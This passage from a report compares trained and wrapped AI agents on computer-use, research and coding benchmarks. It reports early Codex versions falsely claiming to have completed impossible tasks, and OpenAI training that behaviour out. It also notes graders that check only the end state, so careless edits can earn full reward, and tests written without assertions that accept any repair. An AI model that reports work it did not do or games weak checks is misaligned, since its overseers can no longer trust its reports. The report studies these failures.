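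WebArena's sites were not among the 94 that the models practised on. The smaller model gained about half as much there as on OSWorld-Verified, and the larger one about a fifth as much. Some of the skill therefore carried over to new websites, but a 2-point improvement could be due to chance, especially since the largest runs used only one random seed. Imitation websites also lack logins, rate limits and many of the faults that agents meet on real ones.

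Wang and colleagues tested the value of variety separately by training the smaller model to imitate Claude's runs. Spreading about 3,000 runs over 80 environments instead of 10 gave a modest improvement. Doubling the number of runs over the same 80 environments gave a considerably larger one.

The model also learned to combine actions in a single turn, although training did not explicitly reward this. It went from about one tool call per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9, and its attempts became 33% to 45% shorter at the same level of success. For example, it would open the File menu, choose Export and select PDF without waiting for a screenshot after each click. It did not combine actions when the result depended on a network response or a dialog box that it needed to read. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the step limit, because attempts that ran out of steps received less reward.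 A developer could prompt a model to combine actions, but the model would still have to judge when that was safe.

The scoring programs check only the final state of the machine, so a model that deletes a file and recreates it can earn the same reward as one that edits it in place. More training on such tasks can raise the success rate without making the agent more careful.

### Screen control as a general skill

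By 2026, the companies with the highest scores no longer needed a separate model for computer use. These are results on OSWorld-Verified from the official list that Yutori copied on 7 August 2026. All allow 100 steps and only screen-based actions:

| Model | Kind | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | General | 86.0% | 1 August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 83.4% | 1 August 2026 |
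| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | General | 80.7% | 9 July 2026 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B (H Company) | Specialised | 80.4% | 20 April 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 72.1% | 8 March 2026 |

R&D World (2026) reports 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a figure from the company's launch materials. The best models now score well above humans on the original OSWorld. Holo3 shows that specialised training can still bring a much smaller model close to their scores.

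Elaborate harnesses still help. Pointer Agent, which can run code as well as click, scored 81.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9.4 points more than the model alone. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, another such system, has the highest score on the list, 90.2%. But Fable 5, using only the screen, beat Pointer Agent, so waiting a few months for a better model would have raised the score more than that harness did.

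Finding the right item on the screen is no longer the main obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding small items on the screens of professional software. Fortune (2026) reported that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's research vice president, contrasted the new model with a time when the company was "aspirationally training for computer use". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* again listed computer use among the improvements in the company's next release, in November.

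Agents still have difficulty completing long tasks without mistakes. OSWorld 2.0 has tasks that took GPT-6 Astra roughly 40 minutes each, and it gives partial credit for unfinished work. With partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the tasks that need no internet access. Steel, which tracks results on the benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but only 41.7% when every part of a task has to be right. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for that run, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable. Fable 5.1's two scores come from the same run, and the gap between them means the model often did most of a long task correctly but got part of it wrong.

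## Agents trained for research and coding: Deep Research and Codex

Screen agents had to learn to aim a mouse before they could do much else. Research and coding agents work mostly in text, and a chat model can already write a search query or a shell command. Comparing trained and wrapped agents on these tasks therefore shows more clearly what training adds to an agent's decisions. OpenAI released two trained agents for this work in 2025, Deep Research in February and Codex in May, and built both from o3.

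### One run of Deep Research

A run begins with GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, asking the user to clarify the request. ChatGPT then hands the request to the trained version of o3, as Isa Fulford and Edward Sun explained in a talk published by OpenAI (2025). The trained model alternates between reasoning and using tools, which let it search, click links, scroll down pages and run Python code. When asked for each country's ratio of gold medals to total medals at the Tokyo Olympics, it looks up the medal table, then writes code to calculate the ratios. A run on how polymers absorb gases took perhaps hundreds of steps.

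Sun also gave an example of a training question, in which the model had to find a paper from a language-processing conference, published between 2018 and 2023, whose first two authors worked at Google Research, the third at New York University, and the last at both Google Research and Brown University. Finding it may require downloading the list of papers, extracting the authors' names and looking up where each one worked. Checking the answer only requires comparing two titles, which makes the question well suited to reinforcement learning.

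Sun contrasted this with prompting, where developers write instructions and hope the model follows them. Training did not remove that problem entirely. Fulford said that a user who asks for research on 50 different things may get only 10, because the model has limited room for text. OpenAI also warned at launch that the model could mistake rumours for authoritative information and often failed to convey its uncertainty.

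### Three causes of one gap

On Humanity's Last Exam, Deep Research scored 26.6% with its browser and Python, while o1 scored 9.1% without tools. Deep Research scored higher because it had a stronger base model than o1, could look things up and calculate, and had been trained to do both. OpenAI's launch figures don't show how much each advantage contributed.

Scores for plain o3, released two months later, allow a rough separation. AiNews lists o3 at 20.32% without tools and 24.90% with Python and browsing.

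| Model | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| o1, no tools | 9.1% | |
| o3, no tools | 20.3% | 11.2 points |
| o3, Python and browsing | 24.9% | 4.6 points |
| Deep Research | 26.6% | 1.7 points |

On these figures, the better base model accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap, tools for about a quarter, and the special training for a tenth. The training share is probably too low, because OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach the released o3 how and when to use tools, and some of o3's browsing data came from the Deep Research project. Agentic training may therefore also explain part of the 4.6 points. The comparison is also inexact because Deep Research ran on an earlier version of o3.

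An exam of expert knowledge is also a poor test of the benefits of agentic training, because many of its questions need a fact or a calculation more than a long search. GAIA is a better test, since its questions usually require several steps on the web.

### The record that Deep Research broke

OpenAI reported these results on GAIA at launch:

| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
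| Previous record | 67.92% | 67.44% | 42.31% | 63.64% |
| Deep Research, one attempt | 74.29% | 69.06% | 47.60% | 67.36% |
| Deep Research, consensus of 64 attempts | 78.66% | 73.21% | 58.03% | 72.57% |

OpenAI did not name the previous record holder in the table, but *AutoAgent* (2025) lists identical scores for h2oGPTe, a wrapped agent that H2O.ai submitted in December 2024. McKinney (2024), in *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard*, describes a single agent with "minimal scaffolding" and no fine-tuning. Its main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote code to operate many tools, including web search, a browser, file readers and, for difficult reasoning, OpenAI's o1. McKinney defended the simple design by quoting Noam Brown of OpenAI, who had warned developers against spending six months on scaffolding that the next model would make unnecessary.

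The scores come from GAIA's public validation set, which has 53, 86 and 26 questions at its three levels (*Agent KB*, 2025). Deep Research's lead on one attempt therefore amounts to about six questions out of 165. Sampling error alone is nearly 4 points for a score on a set this small. The wrapped agent used a majority vote over three samples, so Deep Research's lead might have been larger with equal attempts. Even so, Deep Research led the wrapper only narrowly, despite being a purpose-trained version of a stronger reasoning model.

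The choice of wrapper made a larger difference. According to *H2O.ai sets the world record in GAIA Agentic AI benchmark with h2oGPTe*, h2oGPTe scored 15 points above Google DeepMind researchers' earlier record, which used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Wrapped rivals

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, tried to reproduce Deep Research soon after its launch. Its *Open-source DeepResearch* notes that GPT-4 without an agent program answered less than 7% of the validation questions correctly. The company's harness, Open Deep Research, let the model act by writing code and scored 55.15% with o1, about 12 points below OpenAI's agent. The Decoder pointed to o3's training on web tasks as a key difference, but reported that Hugging Face still had to improve its browser tools. The two agents also used different base models, so the 12-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of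 training.

Other wrapped agents did better on the same validation questions:

| Agent | Score | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research | 55.2% | o1 |
| h2oGPTe | 63.6% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenHands-Versa | 64.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Deep Research | 67.4% | o3, trained for research |
| OWL | 69.1% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others |
| Manus | 73.4% | Claude and fine-tuned Qwen models |

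*Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) reports the OpenHands-Versa score and a score of 58.2% for OWL in one configuration. The higher figure for OWL comes from *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025).

Manus, a Chinese agent that attracted wide attention in March 2025, was not purely a wrapper. According to Fortune (2025), its co-founder Ji said it used Claude and fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. United Nations University gives the developers' scores as 86.5%, 70.1% and 57.7% at the three levels, which works out at 73.4% overall.

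These rankings are uncertain. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), the developers of a business agent called LENI regraded all their stored GAIA runs and lowered its score from 77.6% to 75.2%. This was still nearly 8 points above Deep Research's score, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also estimated that a model with tools alone would score roughly 60%, and that LENI's planning and recovery steps added about 15 points.

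Leaked answers are a further problem. OpenAI found the validation answers in many places online and blocked several websites during its test. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* reports 75.2% for its own agent on the validation questions but 67.1% on the test questions, whose answers are private. The maintainers of GAIA have since closed the validation leaderboard because it was "no longer informative". Wrapped agents scored about as well as Deep Research, but these scores don't show which agents were better.

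Plain o3 scored less than half as high as Deep Research on GAIA, but the gap probably reflects a poor fit between o3 and its harness as well as any effect of training. Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* lists o3 at 32.73%, and Princeton HAL's *HF Open Deep Research* shows that the harness was Hugging Face's. The smaller o4-mini scored 55.76% in the same harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.76% there and 64.24% in HAL's own general-purpose harness, so Hugging Face's harness evidently suited some models badly.

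### codex-1 against plain o3

Codex allows a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI published results for the trained model and for o3 on the same coding tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes an agent that works for 1 to 30 minutes in its own cloud container, with a copy of the user's code and no internet access. Its model, codex-1, is a version of o3 that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to match human coding style, follow instructions precisely, and keep running tests until they passed.

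*Your Robot Dev Team* gives the scores from OpenAI's charts:

| Test | o3, high reasoning effort | codex-1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | 69.7% | 72.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, eight attempts | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| OpenAI's own software tasks | 70% | 75% |

OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because they would not run on its systems. On the remaining 477, codex-1 solved about 11 more problems than o3 with one attempt and one more with eight. These results are consistent with training having made the model more reliable without increasing the range of problems it could solve, but a difference of 11 problems could also be chance, in which case training may have done very little. The comparison may somewhat understate the benefit of training, because codex-1 ran at medium reasoning effort and o3 at high.

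OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) states that the extra training did not substantially change codex-1's frontier capabilities, and cites the similar SWE-bench results as evidence. Like Anthropic with computer use, OpenAI was explaining why the new agent did not belong in a higher risk category.

The announcement also says that codex-1 performs well without a custom harness, but OpenAI had reported a month earlier that plain o3 set a record on SWE-bench without one. Codex still relied on a long system prompt, which OpenAI published. Any developer could put the same rules in a wrapper: the model must wait for every command to finish, fix problems and retry if automatic checks fail, and run all the checks listed in a project's instruction file.

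### Cleaner patches and honest reports

The larger changes were in how codex-1 behaved. OpenAI says codex-1 consistently produced cleaner patches than o3, ready for a person to review and merge. The company illustrated this with both models' fixes for one bug in an astronomy library but published no measurement. SWE-bench would not measure this difference, because it scores patches only by whether they pass hidden tests.

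Early versions of Codex often claimed to have completed impossible requests, such as changing code that didn't exist. To correct this, OpenAI altered some training environments so that important files were missing or the container held the wrong project. It penalised results that did not match the model's actions and rewarded the model for admitting what was missing. In OpenAI's artificial test cases, the share in which the agent correctly said it could not finish rose from 15% to 85%.

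If the owner of the calendar program asks for a repair to a file that doesn't exist, retrying won't help, and the agent should tell the owner the file is missing. Honest reports also matter for a wrapper that retries, because it must detect when an attempt has failed. A harness could catch some false claims by checking whether the files had changed, and a prompt could ask for honesty, but OpenAI did not report how much either would have raised the 15%. The test cases also resembled those used in training, so the improvement may be smaller on real projects.

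OpenAI's evidence suggests that codex-1 was mainly a better-behaved version of o3, which is still valuable in an agent that people leave to work unsupervised for half an hour.

### Longer work with GPT-5-Codex

In August 2025, OpenAI moved Codex to GPT-5, its new general-purpose model. VentureBeat reports that a specialised version, GPT-5-Codex, replaced it about a month later. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex on larger tasks than fixing a single issue. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), these included building whole projects, reviewing other people's code, and refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

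The clearest gain was in refactoring. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex with a 74.5% success rate on real world coding* reports that GPT-5-Codex succeeded on 51.3% of OpenAI's refactoring tasks, compared with 33.9% for GPT-5. One of these tasks changed 3,541 lines across 232 files. The 17-point gain is several times the gain from training codex-1, on work where missing a single file can spoil the result. Either more reliable steps or new skill could explain a gain of that size, and OpenAI published no scores for repeated attempts that would distinguish between them.

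GPT-5-Codex also learned to match its effort to the task. On the 10% of requests from OpenAI's staff that needed the least text, it used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. On the 10% that needed the most, it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. OpenAI saw it work alone for more than seven hours on some large tasks. A wrapper can set a level of reasoning effort before a run starts, but that setting depends on an estimate of how hard the task will be, while the trained model can revise its plan halfway through.

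A run of several hours can produce more text than fits in a model's context window, which is how much it can take in at once. Codex's command-line harness first handled this by compacting the conversation so far into a shorter form. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, to work across several context windows with compaction. A model trained this way can learn which details it will need after the earlier text is gone, such as which tests were already failing. The harness still carries out the compaction.

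The specialised models also became broader. The Biggish reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored 57% on SWE-Bench Pro and 64% on OSWorld, which does not test code repair. OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5.4, no longer carried the Codex name. *From Codex to GPT-5.4* (Vaughan, 2026) lists it at about 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 75% on OSWorld.

### One agent for research and action

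OpenAI had already begun to merge its agents in July 2025, when ChatGPT agent replaced Operator and incorporated Deep Research. Deep Research could read long articles quickly but could not fill in a form or log in to a website. Operator could do those things but was poor at reading long articles. Casey Chu told Sequoia Capital that many users were asking Operator to do things like research a trip and then book it.

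The merged agent has a text browser, a visual browser and a command line on one virtual computer. It can download a file in the browser, process it with a program and open the result without losing its place. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls the model behind it a new agentic model in the same family as o3. These are some of its results:

| Test | Plain o3 | Deep Research | ChatGPT agent |
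|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 24.9% | 26.6% | 41.6% |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | | 51.5% | 68.9% |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing real spreadsheets) | 23.3% | | 35.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions), with browsing | 95.4% | | 91.4% |

Most of these figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) and the system card. The merged agent did much better on long searches and spreadsheets, although OpenAI does not say how much its base model had improved. Tools also made a large difference. Letting the agent edit spreadsheet files directly raised its score from 35.3% to 45.5%, a gain close to its 12-point lead over o3.

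On short factual questions, o3 with a browser did slightly better than the agent. OpenAI examined some of the agent's answers that were marked wrong and found that its more thorough research had sometimes exposed possible mistakes in the answer key. Even allowing for those, the agent had little room to improve on o3 when one or two searches were enough to answer a question.

A model that becomes better at finishing tasks can become worse at refusing those it should not do. In tests of requests for risky financial actions, such as transfers between accounts, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the version of Operator based on o3.

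Sun told Sequoia Capital that skills learned for research, computer use and making slides had transferred between these tasks, so it made more sense to train a single agent. OpenAI has not published an experiment that measures this transfer, but users found signs of it when many of them gave Deep Research programming tasks, a use its developers had hardly considered.

Chu added that reinforcement learning worked for computer use only after the model could complete basic tasks, which took the team two or three years to achieve. An OpenAI project called World of Bits had tried to train agents on mouse and keyboard actions in 2017, long before such a model existed. Chu guessed that the company now used roughly 100,000 times as much computing power as it did then. Fulford said that the data for reinforcement learning was tiny compared with the data for pretraining. Their account fits the view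 that agentic training builds on abilities the base model already has, though Fulford described the result as new capabilities.

### General models that are already agents

The agents were separate products partly because, when Deep Research came out, ChatGPT's ordinary models could not search, run code and analyse files in one continuous line of reasoning. By April 2025, o3 could do this as a general model. OpenAI announced then that it was combining the reasoning of its o-series models with the conversation and tool use of its GPT series. *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who described the result as "deep research quality in 30 seconds". The description was promotional, but there was real training behind it, and any developer could now pay to use a general model with that training.

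The 2026 releases continued in this direction. GPT-5.4 combined coding and computer use, and the GPT-6 models that followed could also use a computer without a specialised version. OpenAI still trained specialised models such as GPT-5.3-Codex, but the skills developed through that training soon appeared in general models.

A high score for a wrapped agent may therefore reflect the training of its models as well as the wrapping. In June 2026, a system from CustomGPT.ai scored 93.36% on GAIA's private test questions. It combined GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, a mathematics model and a small model for directing tools. The score was far above anything reported in early 2025, but GPT-5 had been good enough to run Codex even before OpenAI made a specialised version of it. Like most wrapped agents of 2026, the system was largely a trained agent running in another company's harness.

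## The same model before and after agentic training

When OpenAI compared Deep Research with o1, the model, the tools and the training had all changed, so readers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the training. Most product launches have this problem. Researchers can avoid it by taking one model, training a copy of it, and running both on the same tasks.

### What a fair test holds fixed

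A fair test uses the same starting model, harness, tools, number of attempts and token budget for both copies. Changing any of these can produce a gain that looks like the effect of training. The test tasks must not appear in the training data. Each copy should also attempt every task several times, because a single attempt cannot show whether training let the model solve new tasks or made it more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

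Using one harness for both copies can be unfair if it suits only one of them. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Qwen3.5-35B from before its developers' post-training on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. It repaired 4% of them when it had to write everything in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when it could reason in ordinary text and use tags only to mark its commands. A comparison run in JSON would have credited training with a gain of 29 percentage points that a change of format can produce. The untrained copy therefore needs a harness it can use and a carefully written prompt.

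### GPT-4 with and without assistant training

METR ran an early test of this kind in March 2024. It had 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering questions from GAIA. Each task allowed 500,000 tokens. The basic harness ran the model in a loop with a command line and Python.

Raw GPT-4 scored 5% in this loop, even with an example of agent behaviour in its prompt. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 30% in the same loop. METR then gave the June version better prompts, more tools, and a second model that picked the best of eight actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. AutoGPT and a ReAct agent built with LangChain, a popular agent library, did worse than the basic loop.

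OpenAI's post-training had taught GPT-4 to follow instructions and, by June 2023, to write tool calls in a fixed format. The jump from 5% to 30% therefore shows how much assistant training itself improved the model's ability to act as an agent. The jump was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness. People who wrapped chat models in 2023 were already relying on training for most of what their agents could do.

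METR warned that it might have overestimated the gap, because it had spent only a day or two working on prompts for the raw model. It had also included some kinds of task only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one task of that kind. METR had used 8,947 human ratings to train the model that picked actions in the best harness, so that harness was not purely a wrapper.

Qin and colleagues designed the raw models' harness more carefully. Each run began with three steps from another model's attempt, which might show relevant files but not the solution. The harness also gave the model one hint if it tried to submit without editing anything, and another if it kept repeating a command. On the full SWE-bench Verified, raw Qwen3.5-35B scored 34.2% and the raw version of MiMo-V2.5, another open model, scored 37.7%. The finished models scored 49.4% and 74.0%, but they used the standard version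 of the harness, so the gaps are only a rough measure of what post-training added.

The finished models were much better at carrying on after a setback. When a test failed, raw Qwen made a valid new edit 32% of the time, while the finished model did so 64% of the time. Raw MiMo ended 35% of its attempts without changing any code, compared with 2% for the finished model.

A raw model in 2026 may already have been trained on examples of agents at work. Qin and colleagues tracked their own model through five stages of pretraining. Its score rose from 10.2% to 27.3% in the stage that added data resembling agent trajectories and trained the model on longer texts. Before that stage, 97% of its tool calls were already valid, so formatting errors don't explain the lower score. As developers move agent data into pretraining, comparisons that start from the raw model will miss part of that data's effect.

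### Reinforcement learning on software issues

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing both methods, end-to-end training and wrapping, on one assistant-trained model, in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*.

Before agentic training, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified in a ReAct-style loop with a command line, search tools and a file editor. Its main problem was writing commands in the wrong format.

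The researchers first had the model make ten attempts at each of 7,249 other issues. They then trained it to imitate the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, leaving out any turns that had caused a format error. This raised the score to 20.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.0%. The intermediate models had context windows half as long as the final model's, so the contribution of each stage is less certain than the total. On issues that were not in the training data, the score rose from 14.5% to 35.0% for those from May 2025 and from 14.6% to 31.7% for those from June.

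Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a similar project, run with the Agentica team, that used only reinforcement learning. The team trained Qwen3-32B for six days on 64 GPUs, using about 4,500 issues from repositories not in SWE-bench Verified. The resulting model, DeepSWE-Preview (unrelated to the 2026 DeepSWE benchmark), scored 42% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 23% before training. Both scores come from runs in R2E-Gym, a harness with a command line, a search tool and a file editor.

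The reward was 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise, yet the model learned to consider unusual inputs and to look for existing tests that its patch might break. It also learned to use about 2,000 tokens to reason about the cause of a bug and only 100 to 200 for a simple step such as running a script. The team excluded from the updates any attempt that reached the limit on time, steps or text length, even if the patch was correct. Otherwise, a model that found a fix by chance and then kept editing random files would be rewarded for the random edits too.

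In the same project, the result depended heavily on the training tasks. Training on two other collections of software issues brought little improvement, often because every attempt at an issue failed. A copy of the model that had first been trained to imitate Claude's trajectories also had not improved after 100 rounds of reinforcement learning.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, came closest to a fair test. They ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, before and after training in the mini-SWE-agent harness, with the same tools, context limits and number of attempts. They trained it on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 270. Its single-attempt score rose from 31.9% to 35.2% after imitation and to 43.0% after reinforcement learning.

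Part of the reward was for writing tests that reject wrong repairs. Before training, the model's typical test contained no assertions, the lines that compare a result with the right answer. For the calendar bug, such a test would call the date function and accept any repair that did not make it crash. After training, the typical test had 11 assertions. Rewarding correct repairs alone would have brought the score to 39.6%, so learning to write better tests accounted for some of the gain but not most of it.

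The researchers had studied all 500 issues, including the 270 used for testing, while designing the method. But the model gained 11.1 points both on repositories that appeared in its training and on those that did not, so it had not simply memorised the training repositories.

### Research and tool use

Kimi-Researcher improved more, but under less certain conditions. Moonshot AI started from an internal Kimi model and trained it to use a search tool, a text browser and a tool for running code. Many of the training tasks were impossible or very slow without a particular tool. The finished agent takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task and visits more than 200 web addresses.

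Moonshot did not say whether the model had the tools when it scored 8.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, so the tools may account for part of the rise to 26.9%. The harness also contributed. Without a way to manage its text, an agent could fill its context window within 10 rounds of tool use. Moonshot's harness keeps important information and discards documents the agent no longer needs, which allows more than 50 rounds. In an early experiment, a model trained with this feature used 30% more rounds and performed better.

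In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with imitation, not with wrapping. They first trained a raw model with 8 billion parameters to imitate 8,000 tool-use dialogues. They then trained one copy with more imitation and another with reinforcement learning, using the same second set of 8,000 harder dialogues for both.

The dialogues involved more than 5,000 tools that did not exist as working programs, so another language model made up their responses. That model also judged the agent against a checklist of yes-or-no conditions. For example, in a dialogue about a van that cost more than the user's $500 target, one condition was that the agent suggest a cheaper option.

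| Test | After the first imitation stage | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning | Finished 8B reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 18.6% | 18.4% | 26.8% | 32.0% |
| BFCL-V4, conversations | 19.4% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| BFCL-V4, web search | 14.0% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| ToolSandbox | 56.2 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.5 |

Reinforcement learning beat the better of the two imitation results by 8 points on τ²-Bench, 10 on BFCL-V4's conversations and 12 on ToolSandbox. The two copies of the model had equal amounts of training data, but reinforcement learning used 64 GPUs for 680 hours, almost certainly far more computation than imitating 8,000 dialogues.

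The last column shows that a developer could have scored higher on τ²-Bench by downloading a finished model of the same size. Training that model further on 5,000 dialogues made for τ²-Bench raised its average from 32.0% to 41.4% with reinforcement learning, but only to 32.8% with imitation. The telecom score rose from 22.4% to 37.0%, even though the dialogues used the benchmark's airline and retail tools but not its telecom tools.

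### More training for an existing agent

By 2026, the starting model had often already been trained as an agent. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) presents an open model with a trillion parameters, built for long software tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained this model further with reinforcement learning, so their results show the effect of more agentic training on a model that has already had some.

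The researchers used 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000, the model had to change a real repository, and in the other 700 it had to produce something in a command-line environment. The reward was the share of hidden checks that passed, or zero if a repository change broke anything that had worked before. A change that passed 3 of 12 checks and broke nothing therefore received 0.25, so the model could learn from tasks it never completed. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, in 216 updates.

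| Benchmark | Tasks | Harness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | mini-SWE-agent | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE benchmark | 113 | mini-SWE-agent | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Terminus 2 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | mini-SWE-agent | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | mini-SWE-agent | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Claude Code | 5.0% | 25.0% |

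The individual scores are uncertain because nearly all come from single runs. The starting scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are public figures, and the researchers' own run of the untrained model on DeepSWE gave 26.5% rather than the public 31.0%. The gains on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-Marathon could each be due to chance, but the gains taken together are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and so has an interest in the result.

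The trained model also needed fewer steps. The median fell from 150 to 98 on the DeepSWE benchmark and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3.

Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at tasks that only the trained model had solved, and describe four changes in behaviour:

- It implemented every requirement. On one task with 20 requirements, the untrained model had built almost the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests.
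- It tested what the task asked for. The untrained model tended to test only the cases its own code was built to handle.
- It kept track of what had to stay the same. The untrained model had removed shifting page layouts from a website partly by deleting two components it was supposed to preserve.
- It found independent ways to check its work. Asked for a program to decompress files, with no sample files available, it first wrote a compressor to make some.

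These examples explain some of the successes, but they don't show how often each behaviour changed, because the researchers chose pairs in which the trained model had succeeded.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, also started from a Kimi model, Kimi K2.5. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on code, followed by reinforcement learning in the harness that customers use. Both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose during reinforcement learning. Cursor tracked this stage on its own, whereas a comparison with the original Kimi K2.5 would also include the effect of the further pretraining. Cursor found that a model trained to summarise its own work made fewer errors than one that relied on a separate prompt for summaries.

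### Reach or reliability

These are the main before-and-after results for each starting model:

| Starting model | Training | Harness | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4 | Assistant training | METR's basic loop | 195 mixed tasks | 5% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Imitation of its own successes, then reinforcement learning | SWE-agent style | SWE-bench Verified | 11.4% | 39.0% |
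| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | R2E-Gym | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | mini-SWE-agent | 270 issues from SWE-bench Verified | 31.9% | 43.0% |
| Internal Kimi model | Reinforcement learning | Moonshot's own (unclear for the first score) | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.6% | 26.9% |
| 8B model after imitation | Reinforcement learning | Benchmark's default | τ²-Bench | 18.6% | 26.8% |
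| Kimi K2.7 Code | More reinforcement learning | mini-SWE-agent | DeepSWE benchmark | 31.0% | 43.4% |

The results for Qwen2.5-72B are some of the better evidence that training widens the range of issues a model can solve. With ten attempts per issue, the share it solved at least once rose from 31.0% to 58.4%. The trained model solved more issues in one attempt than the untrained model solved in ten, so even a wrapper that gave the untrained model ten attempts and a perfect checker would have solved fewer. On the newer issues, however, ten attempts by the untrained model did slightly better than one by the trained model (40.0% against 35.0% for May, and 36.6% against 31.7% for June).

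The first training stage, which used only the model's own successful attempts, raised pass@10 from 31.0% to 43.0%. Much of that gain probably came from the model writing valid commands more consistently.

The results for Qwen3-Coder-30B should also be read with caution. Its pass@8 rose from 46.7% to 60.7% after training, which suggests that it could solve more issues, but the untrained model solved a similar share when the prompt was varied. Mohsin and colleagues ran the untrained model on all 500 issues with eight different sets of instructions on how to approach a repair, and at least one set worked on 61.0% of issues. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of issues and the limits on attempts differed.

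A wrapper could also use some of that reach without access to the right answer. The researchers built a search program that tried different repair locations and methods, and checked that each test failed on the old code and passed on the new code. With the untrained model, the program solved 52.8% of the 500 issues. The trained model, choosing among eight of its own attempts, solved 50.5% of the 270.

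Four attempts can solve at most four times as many questions as one attempt does on average, so a model that scores 8.6% in one attempt cannot exceed 34.4% in four. Kimi-Researcher reached 40.2% in four, so something extended what the agent could do, but the tools may have contributed as well as the training.

DeepSWE-Preview solved 71.0% of issues at least once in 16 attempts. Together AI published no matching figure for Qwen3-32B, the model before agentic training. Golubev and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B solved 44.0% in ten attempts, but they used a different harness and switched off its reasoning. The difference suggests, but doesn't establish, that training enabled the model to solve more of the issues.

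The gains for Kimi K2.7 Code look more like improved reliability. In the untrained model's failed runs on the DeepSWE benchmark, the median run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the runs broke nothing that had worked before. A model that gets this close usually has most of the necessary knowledge. Terminal-Bench 4 could be an exception, since the score rose from 0 to 5 of 66 tasks. But if the untrained model had a 10% chance on each of those five tasks, it would still fail all five 59% of the time. Only repeated attempts could settle this, both for Terminal-Bench 4 and for the CM2 results, which are averages over four runs.

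In tests by Qin and colleagues, whether extra attempts were enough for a raw model to match its finished version varied by model. Raw Qwen3.5-35B solved 50.2% of issues in four attempts, about the same as the finished model did in one. Raw MiMo solved 59.4% in eight attempts, well short of the finished model's 74.0% in one.

Qwen3-Coder-30B completed none of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark in eight attempts, either before or after agentic training, though after imitation training it passed at least one of the required tests on 21 tasks, up from 17. Kimi K2.7 Code, which has more than 30 times as many parameters, solved nearly a third of the same tasks before its extra training.

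## Whether trained skill carries over to a different harness

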